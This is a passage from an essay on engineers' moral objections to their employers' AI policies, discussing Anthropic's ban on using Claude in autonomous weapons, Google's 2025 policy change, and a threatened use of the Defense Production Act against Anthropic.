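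An engineer may also have moral objections to her company's policy because it is too restrictive or too permissive. An Anthropic engineer who thinks autonomous weapons would save lives may object to the ban on using Claude in them, although Amodei wrote in his February statement that the company had offered to help the department make such weapons more reliable and that the department had not accepted. Google's change in 2025 allowed work that some staff had believed, when they joined, the company would never do. A company can reduce the second kind of conflict by telling staff what a project is for and letting them transfer without penalty, which causes little difficulty when only a few object.

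The engineer and the government come into direct conflict only if officials use compulsion. Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, not its staff. If he had done so and won in court, the company might have had to supply Claude without its limits, but any engineer who objected could still have resigned.
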